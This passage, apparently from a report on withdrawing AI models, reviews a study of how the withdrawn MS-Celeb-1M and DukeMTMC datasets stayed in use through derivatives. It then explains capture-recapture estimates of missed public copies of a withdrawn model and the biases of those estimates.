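The best evidence on use after a withdrawal comes from datasets. *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) followed two datasets that their creators took down in April 2019 after criticism over privacy and consent. MS-Celeb-1M was a Microsoft collection of about 10 million face images. DukeMTMC was a collection of video of people on Duke University's campus, made for testing systems that track people across several cameras.

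Peng and colleagues first listed each dataset's derivatives, which in their study include models trained on the data. They then collected papers that cited the original or a derivative, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 1,393 for DukeMTMC. From each set they drew a sample of about 20 percent, spread across publication years, and one of them read the papers to see what data each had used. The samples contained these uses in papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawal:

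| What the papers used | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| Derived dataset | 17 | 72 |
| Model trained on the dataset | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 54 | 73 |

Multiplying by five gives about 270 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 365 of DukeMTMC across all the papers collected. Peng and colleagues treat their counts as lower bounds, because they know of no systematic way to find every derivative.

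Peng and colleagues found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, and only one of the 73 uses involved it. But 63 came from a single derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, which contains cropped images from the original and was still available for download. Counting only uses of the original would therefore have suggested that the withdrawal had almost ended its use. Similarly, the repackaged version of Lens had far more downloads than the unmodified mirror.

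In the full sample, 142 papers used the derivative DukeMTMC-ReID, and 63 of them cited only the derivative's paper. A search for papers citing the original would have missed those 63, or 44 percent, much as a search by base-model tag misses untagged fine-tunes.

A paper from 2020 doesn't prove that its authors obtained the data after April 2019. They might have downloaded it years earlier, or finished the research before the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They don't estimate how often researchers would have used the datasets without the withdrawal, so their figures show that use continued but not how much the withdrawal reduced it.

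Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, 20 of them still available. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) later reported only four projects still using the dataset on 10 December 2022. The later search relied on Google queries combining the dataset's name with "GitHub", so the search method may explain some or all of the drop from 21 to four.

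As with models, people can copy a dataset without loss, keep it offline, publish altered versions and continue using it after the official page is gone. When Tiny Images, another dataset, was withdrawn, its creators asked researchers to delete their copies. Nobody can count how many did, and a developer who withdraws a model can't count deleted copies either.

The comparison is limited because a model trained on MS-Celeb-1M doesn't contain the photographs, whereas a quantized copy contains the withdrawn model's weights at lower precision. The 26 uses through trained models are therefore closer to distillation than to any derivative of a model. Without them, derived datasets account for 17 of the remaining 28 uses, or 61 percent.

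Research papers also give datasets a public record that most models lack. Researchers normally describe the data they use, although Peng and colleagues couldn't identify the exact dataset in 42 of 446 cases. Someone who uses an image generator at home or inside a company has no reason to publish anything. A similar study of papers that used a withdrawn model would be feasible and useful, but it would cover a smaller share of total use.

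### Estimating how many public copies a search has missed

Two separate searches can reveal more than either alone, even about copies that neither found. Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of copies found by the two searches and m is the number found by both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one search finds 40 public copies of a withdrawn model and another finds 30, with 20 in both. The second search found half of the first search's 40 copies. If it also found half of all copies, its 30 are half the total, so the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The searches found 50 different copies between them, which leaves about ten undiscovered. With numbers this small, chance alone gives the estimate a margin of error of about ten.

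The calculation assumes that appearing in one search doesn't make a copy more likely to appear in the other. This assumption often fails for searches of model hubs. If the second search follows links from pages that the first one found, the overlap might rise from 20 to 25. The estimate would then drop to 48, although the number of copies hasn't changed.

An estimate based on the overlap between two searches can be far too low even when the overlap looks reasonable. Suppose there are 120 public copies, of which 60 keep the original title and 60 have a new one. Both searches look for the original title, so neither can find a renamed copy. If one finds 40 of the 60 copies with the original title and the other finds 30, about 20 will be in both by chance. The estimate is then 40 × 30 / 20 = 60, which is correct for copies with the original title but half the true total.

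Using different search methods reduces this bias. One search could use titles and base-model tags, while the other compares file hashes across all repositories. But searches that cover different places cause the opposite error. If one covers mainly Hugging Face and the other mainly ModelScope, they may have only five copies in common, and the estimate rises to 240. Both searches should therefore cover the same hubs at about the same time and use the same definition of a copy.

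The method can't estimate the number of private copies, because neither search can find them. If 5,000 people kept the model on their own disks, the searches would still find 40 and 30 copies, with 20 in common, and the estimate would still be 60.
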